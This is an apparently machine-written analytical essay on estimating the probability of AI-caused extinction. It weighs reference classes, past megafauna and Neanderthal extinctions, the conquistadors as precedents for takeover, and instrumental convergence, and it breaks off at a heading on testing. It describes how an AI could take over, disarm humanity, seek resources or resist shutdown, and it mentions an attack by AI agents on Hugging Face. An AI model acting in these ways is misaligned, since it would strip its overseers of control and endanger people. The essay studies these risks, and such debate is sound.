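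No warning of human extinction has come true, though nobody would be alive to record it if one had. Surviving many feared threats is still evidence against a very high risk from each. If ten inventions had each carried a 50% risk of extinction, humanity would have had about one chance in a thousand of surviving them all. But we can't use ten survivals to distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk, because humanity would probably have survived in either case. Freitas-Groff's estimates for past threatening inventions therefore ranged from 0.6% to 6.3%, depending partly on whether the list contained individual inventions or broad categories.

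Skeptics also point to how slowly inventions usually spread. Rosenberg and colleagues report that skeptics said old technologies last longer than predicted, that people get attached to what they already use, and that a product widely available in 2030 should have had a consumer market by 2023. One skeptic thought virtual reality might meet that deadline but humanlike robots would not. Anything an AI system invented, including a weapon, would also take time to build and deploy. Some concerned participants took this seriously, and one called the delay from integrating AI into the economy the skeptics' most interesting and helpful point.

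Slow adoption is a good reason to expect later economic effects, but a weaker reason to expect safety. Most delays come from customers and companies deciding whether to buy something, and a dangerous AI system might not need many buyers. Concerned participants argued that it could act without robots, through computer networks or by bribing and blackmailing people into acting for it. They also expected AI to speed up AI research, which already takes place inside the companies that build AI.

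Assuming slow change has also led to poor forecasts of what AI can do. In the XPT, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. The skeptics' assumption about adoption could still be right, since passing an exam is different from reorganizing an economy. But a forecaster should apply it only to the stages that depend on adoption.

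### Sudden breaks with the past

The Industrial Revolution is the standard example of a time when extrapolating from the past would have failed. The world economy grew by well under 0.1% per year for most of history, but has grown by about 3% per year in recent decades. Someone in 1700 who relied on thousands of years of slow growth would have badly underestimated growth over the next three centuries.

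Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how likely the economy was to make another such jump, growing by more than 15% in some year by 2070. The median answer was 43% among the concerned participants and 2% among the skeptics. The two groups' answers didn't overlap, since the lowest forecast from a concerned participant was 15% and the highest from a skeptic was 11.2%.

But the Industrial Revolution took generations, and the human population grew much larger during it. It is evidence that technology can transform the world faster than earlier history would suggest, and that people can survive such a transformation. The participants also disagreed about how faster growth would affect survival. Ten of the 22 thought growth above 15% would make an existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four expected no effect. Some of the eight reasoned that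 an economy growing that fast would show that people had learned to control very capable AI.

To get a high prior, a forecaster needs a class of past cases in which catastrophe was common. Concerned forecasters most often use species that met a smarter newcomer, because about half of all large land animal species died out after humans arrived. The result depends heavily on which newcomers are counted. Freitas-Groff got 50% by counting only humans, but the average fell to 6.25% with all eight great ape species included and to 0.11% with about 450 primate species, since no other primate is known to have wiped out a species. One concerned participant in the adversarial collaboration lowered their forecast after learning more about how often other species died out once humans appeared.

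### The reply that nothing is similar enough

Many concerned forecasters would rather not use these classes. They argue that if AI changes the world as much as they expect, base rates from before the change are a poor guide to what follows, so a forecaster should instead examine how the technology works.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that no suitable class exists, but they conclude that numerical estimates are too unreliable to justify government policy. They compare AI with asteroids, whose large impacts are also too rare to count. Astronomers can use physics to extrapolate from the thousands of small impacts they have observed, but AI researchers have no comparable model. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths are not evidence about whether people will develop superintelligence or lose control of it.

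If that is right, it undermines low estimates as much as high ones. A forecaster who rejects every reference class can't then justify an estimate of 0.1% by saying that nothing like this has happened before. One concerned participant drew the more modest conclusion that nobody should start out extremely confident when different classes suggest different priors. This seems better supported, and it is a good argument against a prior of one in a million, but it doesn't justify an estimate of 20%.

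Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that uniqueness is a matter of degree, so there's still some reason to look at imperfect reference classes. Critics call the resulting debate "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps responding with its favorite comparison. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are plainly more plausible than others, and that listing them at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate.

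### How one weighting can produce the whole gap

A simple calculation shows how much depends on that reliance. Suppose two forecasters consider only two classes, humanity's survival and smarter newcomers.

For survival, they use Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. If an event hasn't occurred in *n* years, the rule gives the chance that it will occur at least once in the next *m* years as

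m ÷ (n + m + 1)

With 300,000 years of survival and 74 years left until 2100, this is 74 ÷ 300,075, or about 0.025%. For smarter newcomers, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50%, an illustrative number that many people would reject.

Each forecaster now decides how much weight, *w*, to put on the newcomer class, with the rest going to survival:

prior = w × 50% + (1 − w) × 0.025%

| Weight on smarter newcomers | Resulting prior |
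|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.12% |
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 40% | 20% |

The top and bottom rows match the final medians of the skeptics and the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration. Those medians cover more than extinction, so the comparison with a survival record is approximate. The two forecasters could agree about every fact in both records and still give estimates more than 160 times apart because they disagree about one weight.

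A skeptic who accepts the 50% base rate can stay at 0.12% only by being about 99.8% sure that the newcomer comparison is the wrong one. Giving that comparison a 5% weight produces a prior of 2.5%, which is higher than any skeptic's forecast at the end of the study. The concerned forecaster depends just as heavily on the 50%. If the newcomer class includes all the great apes, its base rate falls to 6.25%. No weight can raise the prior above that, so the forecaster would need other evidence to get to 20%.

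Real forecasters don't usually do this arithmetic, and their final numbers also reflect arguments about AI itself. The example shows only that the choice of classes could account for the entire gap before anyone considers those arguments.

### Where this step goes wrong

Relying on a single class means setting *w* at zero or 100%. Arguments such as "humanity has always survived" and "look what happened to the mammoths" require that much certainty about a comparison, though few people would defend that certainty if they had to state it.

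Forecasters can also easily choose a class that gives the answer they already believe. Someone who expects catastrophe can keep adding details to the description of AI (it is smarter than us, it spreads quickly, it has its own goals) until the arrival of humans is the only past case that fits. A skeptic can describe AI as a new kind of software and find millions of harmless examples. A forecaster can guard against this by writing down the classes and weights before doing the calculation, then repeating it with the weights an opponent would choose.

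The lack of a precedent doesn't justify putting the risk at zero. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a prior of zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Extremely small priors have nearly the same effect. One skeptic began the adversarial collaboration at one in a billion and would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about ten million to reach 1%.

The fact that an event will either happen or not doesn't justify starting at one half. By that reasoning, there would be a 99.9% chance that at least one of ten unrelated disasters that have never happened will occur. The starting probability also depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. An even split between extinction, permanent loss of control and a good future gives extinction one third rather than one half.

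Laplace's rule has the same assumption built in. As *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* explains, the rule usually overestimates the chance of unprecedented events because it gives them a 50% chance in the very first period. That starting value hardly matters when the count covers 300,000 years. But a forecaster might reasonably start counting in 1945, when people first had nuclear weapons, because earlier centuries had no comparable technology. The same formula then gives a 47% chance of extinction by 2100, mostly because of the initial 50%.

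Counting something other than years also changes the result. *A toy model for technological existential risk* applies the rule to dangerous technologies, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's analogy of invention as drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball means extinction. If humanity has drawn ten balls so far and none was black, the rule gives a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8%, that the next one is black. That is more than 300 times the figure from counting years of survival. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends replacing the initial 50% with a lower probability based on common sense or a reference class, so the forecaster still has to choose a starting probability.

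## Judging whether smarter species and societies displace their rivals

Relying on the comparison with smarter newcomers raises the question of how often they ruin the species and societies they meet. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned group considered humanity's prospects grim as soon as AI is much more capable than people. That view depends on the dominance assumption, the starting belief that much smarter agents tend to gain power over less smart ones, often ruining them.

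### Where the assumption comes from

The British mathematician I. J. Good published an early version of this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and people would soon be far behind. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

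Later writers turned to other species to explain why that proviso matters. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and argued that humanity's fate could come to depend on machines in the same way. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes a 2015 talk in which Bostrom asked why chimpanzees and Neanderthals never "flicked the off switch to humanity". He answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent system would be much better at both. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the name "gorilla problem" to the question of whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines.

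The most careful version is Richard Ngo's "second species" argument. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, claimed a significant chance, unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it, that four things will happen:

1. People will build AI systems much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with ours.
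4. They will gain control of humanity's future.

The history of other species is mostly relevant to the last step. Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher who writes about AI risk, calls the species comparison "very far from airtight logic" in a passage that AI Impacts quotes, but he still uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the danger.

The dominance assumption combines the claim that greater intelligence brings power over others with the claim that this power ends in the weaker party's extinction. The two need separate evidence, and gorillas are good evidence for only the first. People have taken most of their habitat, and conservationists class both gorilla species as critically endangered, but neither has died out. Mountain gorillas number a little over a thousand, and their population has grown because people chose to protect them. Ngo's argument likewise covers only the loss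 of control, not extinction.

Separating the claims can change an estimate a lot. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that much smarter machines would take control and a 10% chance that humanity would die out if they did. The chance of extinction through takeover is then 6%. Changing the 10% to 50% raises that chance to 30%, even though the forecaster's view of intelligence and power hasn't changed.

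One concerned participant in the adversarial collaboration tried to find out whether a skeptic rejected the dominance assumption itself or only its application to AI. The participant asked the skeptic to imagine that aliens much smarter than us landed on Earth and wanted an atmosphere that would poison us. Someone who would stay calm rejects the assumption itself, while someone who would be terrified of the aliens but not of AI rejects only its application to AI. The skeptic accepted the distinction but wouldn't rule out either position, and the two ran out of time.

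### Large animals after humans arrived

Large mammals provide the best evidence of what happens when a much more capable species arrives. *Assessing the Causes of Late Pleistocene Extinctions on the Continents* (Barnosky, Koch and colleagues, 2004) counts extinctions by genus, a group of closely related species. The table shows how many genera of mammals heavier than 44 kilograms each continent lost over roughly the last 50,000 years.

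| Continent | Share of large-mammal genera lost |
|---|---|
| Africa | 21% |
| Eurasia | 35% |
| North America | 72% |
| South America | 83% |
| Australia | 88% |

The continents where humans and their ancestors had lived longest lost the smallest share of their large animals. A common explanation is that African animals evolved alongside human hunters whose skills improved slowly, while animals in Australia and the Americas met skilled hunters suddenly. If that is right, the high extinction rates are evidence about sudden arrivals, and a more gradual arrival would do less damage.

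Climate change is the other possible cause of the American extinctions, which came as the last ice age was ending. Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014) compared the two explanations in *Global Late Quaternary Megafauna Extinctions Linked to Humans, Not Climate Change*, using 177 large mammal species that disappeared between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. They found that the severity of the losses closely followed each region's history of human settlement, while climate had only a weak effect, limited to Eurasia.

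Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021) reached a different conclusion about North America in *Climate Change, Not Human Population Growth, Correlates with Late Quaternary Megafauna Declines in North America*. They used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a rough measure of how many people and large animals were alive. The animals' decline matched changes in temperature better than it matched growth in the human population. This is a reason not to attribute the whole decline to hunting, but it doesn't rule out hunting as a cause, because a small number of hunters could leave few remains and still wipe out an animal that has one calf every few years.

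Islands make it easier to separate the effects of humans from those of climate. Ground sloths in the Caribbean lived through the same warming as those on the mainland but survived for thousands of years longer, disappearing only after people reached the islands. In New Zealand, nine species of moa, flightless birds that included some taller than a person, died out within about two centuries of the first Polynesian settlement around 1300, with no comparable change in climate at the time. Humans probably caused most of the worldwide losses, with climate adding to the damage in some places.

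These extinctions are still weaker evidence about intelligence than their number suggests. They cover many species and several continents, but the newcomer was human every time. If something other than intelligence made humans so destructive, such as fire, thrown weapons or a willingness to eat almost anything, then every case is flawed evidence for the same reason.

Newcomers with little or no intelligence have also caused extinctions. The brown tree snake, which people accidentally brought to Guam in the 1940s, wiped out most of the island's native forest birds. Scheele and colleagues (2019) attributed the presumed extinction of 90 amphibian species to a fungal disease that people spread around the world. In both cases, the native species had no defense against the newcomer. These cases give reason to worry about powerful and unfamiliar arrivals in general, but they weaken the idea that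 the gap in intelligence causes extinctions.

Intelligence doesn't predict which animals dominate others, either. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but haven't dominated them in any obvious sense. When humans spread, most species of elephants and their relatives disappeared despite their intelligence, while rats flourished. Size and slow breeding mattered more than intelligence. The general claim that smarter species gain power therefore depends heavily on the single example of humans.

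### Neanderthals and other humans

Several other kinds of humans, our closest competitors, lived at the same time as *Homo sapiens*, but only our species remains. In the adversarial collaboration, a skeptic thought AI would be catastrophic only if it had an unlimited goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. A concerned participant replied that ordinary goal-seeking would be enough in a sufficiently powerful system, and compared the danger to what other humans faced when our species appeared.

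But it's unclear how much our ancestors contributed to those disappearances. Some other humans may have died out before meeting them. The last known *Homo erectus* lived on Java more than 100,000 years ago, probably well before our species arrived. The evidence of contact is clearest for the Neanderthals and the Denisovans, a related group from Asia, because both left DNA in people alive today.

Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours, though brain size is a crude guide to intelligence. Higham and colleagues (2014) estimated that they disappeared from Europe about 40,000 years ago, after overlapping with modern humans for 2,600 to 5,400 years. The timing suggests that our ancestors may have contributed by competing for the same game, bringing diseases or fighting, but archaeologists have found little direct evidence of large-scale killing.

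Neanderthals were also already vulnerable because there were so few of them. In *Inbreeding, Allee Effects and Stochasticity Might Be Sufficient to Account for Neanderthal Extinction*, Vaesen and colleagues (2019) simulated populations of 50 to 5,000 individuals. An Allee effect is a drop in breeding success when a population gets small, for example because mates are hard to find. Combined with inbreeding and chance variation in births and deaths, it could drive even the larger populations extinct within 10,000 years without any competition from modern humans. If Neanderthals did die out this way, there would need to be another explanation for why it coincided with the arrival of modern humans.

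Interbreeding further complicates the story. People whose ancestry is mostly from outside Africa get roughly 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, and some people in Oceania and the Philippines get several percent from Denisovans. Neanderthals no longer exist as a distinct group, but to some extent a larger population absorbed them. AI Impacts quotes a 2017 argument by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for a similar outcome with machines. He expected conflict between two species that both want to be dominant, and thought a merger of people and AI was probably the best case.

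This record led one concerned participant to lower their estimate of existential catastrophe from 22.9% to 17.5%, Rosenberg and colleagues report in an appendix. The participant had been using *Homo sapiens* "causing the extinction of other homo species" as a reference class, and had found evidence that it was "substantially less bleak" than they first thought. The researchers removed the link to that evidence to protect the participant's anonymity, so others can't judge whether it justified the change. The update is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 0.7. Someone who treats the disappearance of the Neanderthals as a central precedent could reasonably lower their estimate further if they came to think our ancestors mostly absorbed a population that was already failing.

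### How the group and the clock change the base rate

The same history can give a base rate of anywhere from zero to 100%, depending on which species a forecaster counts.

| Group | Period | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Great apes other than humans | Since 1500 | 0 of 7 species |
| All mammals | Since 1500 | About 1.4% |
| All mammals | Last 126,000 years | About 6% |
| Plant-eating mammals of a metric ton or more | Last 50,000 years | 46 of 57 species (81%) |
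| Other humans known to have met ours | Last 60,000 years | 2 of 2 groups |

The row for all mammals since 1500 reflects a little over 80 known extinctions among roughly 6,000 species. Many of the lost species lived on islands, and some others probably vanished before any scientist described them. *The Past and Future Human Impact on Mammalian Diversity* (Andermann, Faurby and colleagues, 2020) lists the 351 extinctions in the longer count. The figure for the largest plant-eaters is from Svenning and colleagues (2024), who reviewed the extinctions of the last 50,000 years. Humans didn't necessarily cause every loss in the table, so the rates are closer to upper limits on the losses the newcomer caused.

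It isn't obvious which row humanity belongs in. We are large and slow to breed, like the animals that did worst. But we also live almost everywhere and number more than eight billion, which makes us more like rats than mammoths. One skeptic calculated that if only the subsistence farmers of rural Papua New Guinea survived a disaster, more than seven million people would be left. Putting humanity in the row for close competitors assumes that AI systems would need the same things we do, just as Neanderthals and our ancestors hunted the same animals.

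The length of the period matters just as much. Four in five species of the largest plant-eaters disappeared, but if those losses had been spread evenly over 50,000 years, a given species would have had about a 0.24% chance of dying out in any 74-year period, the time left until 2100. The same calculation for all mammals since 1500 gives about 0.2%. Both figures are close to the skeptics' final median of 0.12%.

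A concerned forecaster can fairly object that the losses weren't spread evenly over time, so the rate should be measured from the newcomer's arrival. The moa survived for millions of years and then vanished within two centuries of people's arrival, and an average over its whole history would not have shown that danger. But even after the newcomer arrived, the process often took longer than the 74 years to 2100. Neanderthals lasted for thousands of years after modern humans entered Europe. To get a high probability for this century from these precedents, a forecaster also has to believe that AI would act much faster than stone-age hunters did.

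It is unclear from the record why some species survive under a more powerful one. Skeptics in the adversarial collaboration pointed to cockroaches and ants, which people kill indoors but have never tried to eliminate worldwide. A concerned participant asked how they would feel if an AI could exterminate humanity with less than 0.1% of its resources. Two of the skeptics agreed that this would affect their forecasts, and one of them wondered whether people would get rid of ants if it took so small a share of their resources. Another skeptic noted that humans have caused many extinctions without intending to. Most human-caused extinctions happened this way, because people wanted meat or farmland and the animals' survival didn't matter enough to stop them.

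### What the conquistadors accomplished

Human history offers faster examples of small groups overpowering large ones. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, used three of them to argue against the common assumption that an AI system would need godlike technology, or more strength than the rest of the world combined, to take over. He noted that he wasn't a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI, and argued only that such conquests are occasionally possible.

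Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. He took its emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlán, lost control of the city and had to fight his way out. In 1521 he came back with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, and won.

Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He ambushed the emperor at a meeting and ruled through hostages and puppets, though the Spanish needed another 40 years to complete their control. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean in the years after 1506. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

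Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone explains these victories. He thinks that if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they would probably not have conquered Mexico, despite knowing it far better than Cortés did. He guesses that experience also gave the Europeans an advantage in strategy and diplomacy. The Portuguese had been taking ports along the African coast for generations, and Pizarro could copy Cortés.

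In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described conquest as a process of convincing people to obey. A conqueror doesn't have to defeat everyone at once, because each victory brings in allies for the next battle and people join the side they expect others to join. Kokotajlo had already applied a similar idea to AI in the earlier post, by imagining a war in which one human faction takes advice from AI systems, wins, and then finds that the advisers are in charge.

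Readers replied that disease explained much of the success of the Spanish conquests. Smallpox struck Tenochtitlán in 1520 and killed the emperor who had driven the Spanish out, and an epidemic had hit the Incas before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo responded by limiting his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew the limit after reading three history books. His best evidence is Afonso, who had no help from plague or civil war.

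The argument depends partly on how much a society weakens when an epidemic kills a large share of its people. If strength falls only in proportion to deaths, Cortés's original 500 men were still vastly outnumbered. But an epidemic can also kill the leaders and break the chain of command, leaving far less resistance than you would expect from the number of survivors. Even so, the worst losses in Mexico came in the decades after the conquest, so they can't explain the victory of 1521.

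The role of local allies is a stronger objection. Kokotajlo himself estimates that native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army. Many of them fought because the Aztecs had conquered or threatened them, and they used the Spaniards as much as the Spaniards used them. The war looks more like a huge rebellion that a small group of foreigners ended up controlling than like 500 men defeating an empire. Institutions also helped the Spanish, who could govern through local nobles and take over existing systems of tribute and forced labor.

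This makes the conquests less surprising but not necessarily more reassuring, because a newcomer that can exploit existing rivalries and institutions needs less strength of its own. The objection does weaken the inference from intelligence to power. Historians don't think the Spaniards were smarter than the Aztecs, so the conquests are evidence about weapons, organization and experience. Kokotajlo suggests that superior intelligence might give an AI the same benefits as experience, but none of the three conquests tests that.

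Much of the evidence for the Spaniards' cunning also comes from the Spaniards. Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire* that the conquerors wrote many of the surviving accounts and presented their exploitation as a just war.

Three victories are also not enough to estimate how often such attempts succeed. Kokotajlo chose Cortés and Pizarro because they were famous, predicted that he would find a similar case from the same period, and then found Afonso. That is a slightly better test than picking all three in advance, but a search for successful conquerors will usually find one. When someone at the talk asked about failures, he estimated that half a dozen to a dozen other expeditions had wandered the Americas without finding much, and that their members had starved or otherwise died.

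Other attempts failed more clearly. In 1513, Afonso failed to capture Aden, at the mouth of the Red Sea, which left his plan to control the region's trade incomplete. Chinese fleets defeated Portuguese ships in 1521 and 1522. In the nineteenth century, Japan faced Western powers with far better weapons, copied their technology and remained independent. These cases suggest that a well-organized state with time to learn can hold off a more advanced rival. The three conquests are good evidence that a small force can take over a much larger society, but they can't support a high base rate for such takeovers.

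They are weaker still as precedents for extinction. Koch and colleagues (2019) estimated that about 60 million people lived in the Americas in 1492 and that the population had fallen by around 90% by 1600, mostly through disease, along with war, forced labor and the collapse of societies. But the peoples of Mexico and Peru didn't die out, and more than 23 million people in Mexico identified as Indigenous in the 2020 census. The Spanish had a practical reason to keep people alive, because they wanted labor and tribute, but a newcomer that didn't need human workers would lack that reason.

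*Cortes, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* extends the comparison, arguing that power seekers behave in similar ways whether they are people or machines. It concedes that the argument relies on assumptions that might not hold, including that developers fail to align AI with human wishes and that competing AI systems emerge.

### Culture, cooperation and individual brains

The main objection to the idea that intelligence brings power is that humans never got their power from individual brains. AI Impacts lists this among its counterarguments, suggesting that humans may dominate other species because they can communicate and store knowledge in culture and objects. *Homo sapiens* appeared around 300,000 years ago, and for most of that time people lived in small bands with little power over the rest of the planet. From their first appearance to the industrial age, people's knowledge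 changed much more than their brains did.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made the fullest case for this in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The explorers tried to live on nardoo, a fern that local Aboriginal people ate, but didn't know the full method of preparing it, which removes a substance that destroys vitamin B1. They ate plenty and still wasted away. The only survivor of the stranded group was the man the local people took in. The explorers were presumably no less intelligent than the local people, but they lacked knowledge that had taken generations to build up.

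Experiments with young children support the same view. Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave a large set of mental tests to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tasks involving space, quantities and cause and effect, but far better on social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone else. If social skill is our main early advantage, much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from our ability to learn from one another.

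Intelligence still matters. Chimpanzees have had just as long to accumulate a culture and have built only a modest one, so building a civilization evidently requires a certain kind of mind. Ngo includes culture in the argument from the start, describing human intelligence as what lets us "coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology". The dispute is about whether an AI smarter than any one person would therefore be more powerful than people collectively.

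In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, argues that AI would not displace humans simply by being smarter. She thinks a single person's intelligence is the wrong standard, because an AI system that seeks power would face people who work together, draw on what earlier generations learned and have machines of their own. "Cognitive ability" is also too broad a term for a forecast. A calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic but has no power, so anyone who predicts that smarter AI will displace humans has to specify which abilities bring power.

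The cleverest people seldom rule. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) compared Swedish chief executives with other men using the tests Sweden gave to military recruits. The median head of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, so hundreds of thousands of Swedes scored higher but didn't run a large company. Ambition, connections, health and luck also matter, and a leader can hire cleverer people.

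A concerned forecaster can answer that the range of intelligence among humans is too narrow to reveal much. The smartest person alive has one body, works a limited number of hours and isn't vastly more capable than the next thousand people. Chimpanzees can't run companies, so a large enough gap does seem decisive. This is reasonable, but we have no intermediate case to observe, such as a creature smarter than people by half the gap between us and chimpanzees, so nobody knows where intelligence would begin to outweigh numbers, money and allies.

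The better reply is that power does come from culture and cooperation, and that AI systems could have more of both. Ngo expects copying, cultural learning and self-improvement among many AI systems to be important in the transition to superintelligence. A person takes about two decades to raise and educate, and what one surgeon learns doesn't automatically improve any other surgeon. A developer can copy a trained AI system onto as many computers as it can afford, and every copy starts with everything the original learned in training. If one copy finds a better method, engineers can use its work to train the next version, and every copy of that version will have the skill. Henrich's evidence is then a reason for concern, because it suggests that a population that learns from its members faster than we do could overtake us even if no member were a genius.

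However, many copies of an AI don't necessarily have the abilities of a civilization. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* includes the claim that humanity's numbers and diversity could defeat AI even if it became much smarter than any individual, because no number of duplicates or variants would be smarter than all people together. Thousands of copies of one system may share blind spots and make the same mistake at once, whereas people with different training and interests can catch one another's errors. The argument is stronger against a few systems of roughly human ability than against millions of far more capable ones, and developers could reduce shared mistakes by training varied systems.

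Cooperation is harder to predict than copying. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to coordinate well enough to conquer the world even while competing fiercely with one another, as the conquistadors did. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war during their conquest. But Kokotajlo can only partly explain why no local ruler managed to play the Spaniards off against each other. He assumes that they "were united in the ways that mattered", which is what needs explaining. People can also use AI systems against other AI systems, so a conflict might not simply be between humans and machines. Whether copies would work together against their owners depends on their goals, which we can't learn from evidence about mammoths or Aztecs.

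## Deciding whether that pattern carries over to AI

Some people would be terrified of smarter aliens but are calm about smarter machines. They take the examples of the mammoths and the Aztecs seriously but think AI is a different kind of newcomer. Developers choose what an AI system is for, and it has no hands. Rival companies will probably build many such systems, none of which will have evolved over millions of years of competition to survive. A forecaster who thinks one of these differences rules out a takeover can put the chance of extinction near zero, while one who thinks they only make a takeover harder will put it lower than the record of other species suggests, but perhaps not by much.

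The best-known argument that AI fits the pattern is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. They claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die. In a shorter MIRI statement, written with four colleagues, they argue for this in four steps: AI won't stop improving at the human level, a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, those goals will very likely be wrong, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.

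An AI would not have to hate people to wipe them out. Yudkowsky and Soares fear an AI that would want to use the planet for something else, and UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren't telling us* (2025) compared the danger to the harm humans have unintentionally done to chimpanzees.

### What an AI would be trying to do

Many people first object that a machine doesn't want anything. The Fields Medal-winning mathematician Timothy Gowers relied on this objection in a conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes the debate as a stack of layers, with newcomers' objections at the bottom, the standard replies above them, and answers to those replies higher up. He now places his own earlier arguments in the bottom layer. He has since joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety,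 and he found Yudkowsky and Soares's book better than he expected. He still considers himself far too uncertain to argue for any particular view of the risk.

The standard reply is that feelings don't matter. A chess program has no feelings about its queen, but it protects the queen because programs that do win more games. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from AI agents, since companies train them to finish long tasks despite obstacles. For a forecast, the useful question is whether an AI will keep working toward a result when people try to stop it.

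Concerned forecasters think the pattern will carry over to AI because of instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. An AI assigned to cure a disease and another assigned to make money could both do better with more computers, and neither can finish if someone turns it off. Grace gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could settle on red cubes, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, each has a reason to take the other's share.

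The agents in Grace's example always do whatever best serves a fixed goal, and Grace doubts that AI systems will be that single-minded. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the hypothesis with decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, by asking how an ideally rational agent would behave if its desires were random. Gallow found that it would lean toward leaving less to chance, protecting its current desires, and keeping more options open. He didn't find that it would generally lean toward acquiring resources, and he concluded that the results support a prediction of catastrophe only weakly at best.

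Arepo (2026), who isn't a specialist, goes further in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, arguing that nobody has defined the idea clearly enough to make real predictions from it, and that even its best version describes AI behavior poorly. Arepo also criticizes people who use it to explain the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Vagueness is a good reason to distrust an estimate near 100% that relies on instrumental convergence. It is a weaker objection to the modest claim that an AI with a long and difficult task will often find extra access useful, because that claim doesn't have to hold for every possible agent.

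Instrumental convergence would matter much less if developers could reliably give an AI the goal they had in mind. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) shows one way this can fail. The researchers trained an AI to play a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the character still ran skillfully to the right-hand end and often ignored the coin. The AI had learned a goal that matched the intended one during training, so its training scores did not reveal the difference.

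Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with human evolution. Natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, but it produced people who enjoy artificial sweeteners and use contraception. The philosopher William MacAskill replied in a 2025 review that AI developers, unlike evolution, are trying to make something that will pursue the intended goal in new surroundings. They can test an AI in many situations, correct it in detail and examine its internal workings. He also complained that the book blurs the difference between an imperfect goal and a catastrophic one.

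These are good reasons to think developers will do better than evolution did. In the coin game, moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels made the failure less common. But the researchers knew to vary the coin's position, whereas developers of a superintelligence would have to vary the features that matter without knowing in advance what they are.

Counting possible goals is weak evidence about which goals an AI will have, because training doesn't pick goals at random. Some skeptics argue that only a tiny fraction of possible goals require everyone's death, but a concerned forecaster can answer that only a tiny fraction require people to live and flourish. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope pointed out in 2024 that the same kind of counting would predict that AI systems always fail on new data, since most ways to fit a set of examples are useless outside it, yet trained systems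 usually handle new data fairly well.

The skeptics' comparison with cockroaches, which people have never tried to wipe out, has a weakness besides how easy extermination might be for an AI. People could switch off an AI or build a rival to it, a kind of threat that cockroaches don't pose to us. An AI would therefore have a reason to disarm humanity, though it could do that without killing everyone.

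Today's systems also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which might give them something like human values. Concerned writers have often warned that human values are fragile, so that a copy with one piece missing could be worthless. Grace responds by comparing values to faces, noting that AI systems learned from photographs to generate faces that look entirely human. MIRI's researchers would reply that knowing what people value is different from caring about it. A system that has read every novel can write a convincing murderer as well as a convincing nurse, and its training determines which character it acts like.

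Paul Christiano has argued that a superintelligence might keep humanity alive even if it cared about people only slightly, because doing so would take so few of its resources. His argument is a reason to lower estimates of the chance of extinction, but not of the chance of losing control, so it should have little effect on someone whose p(doom) includes permanent disempowerment.

### Whether testing would catch the problem

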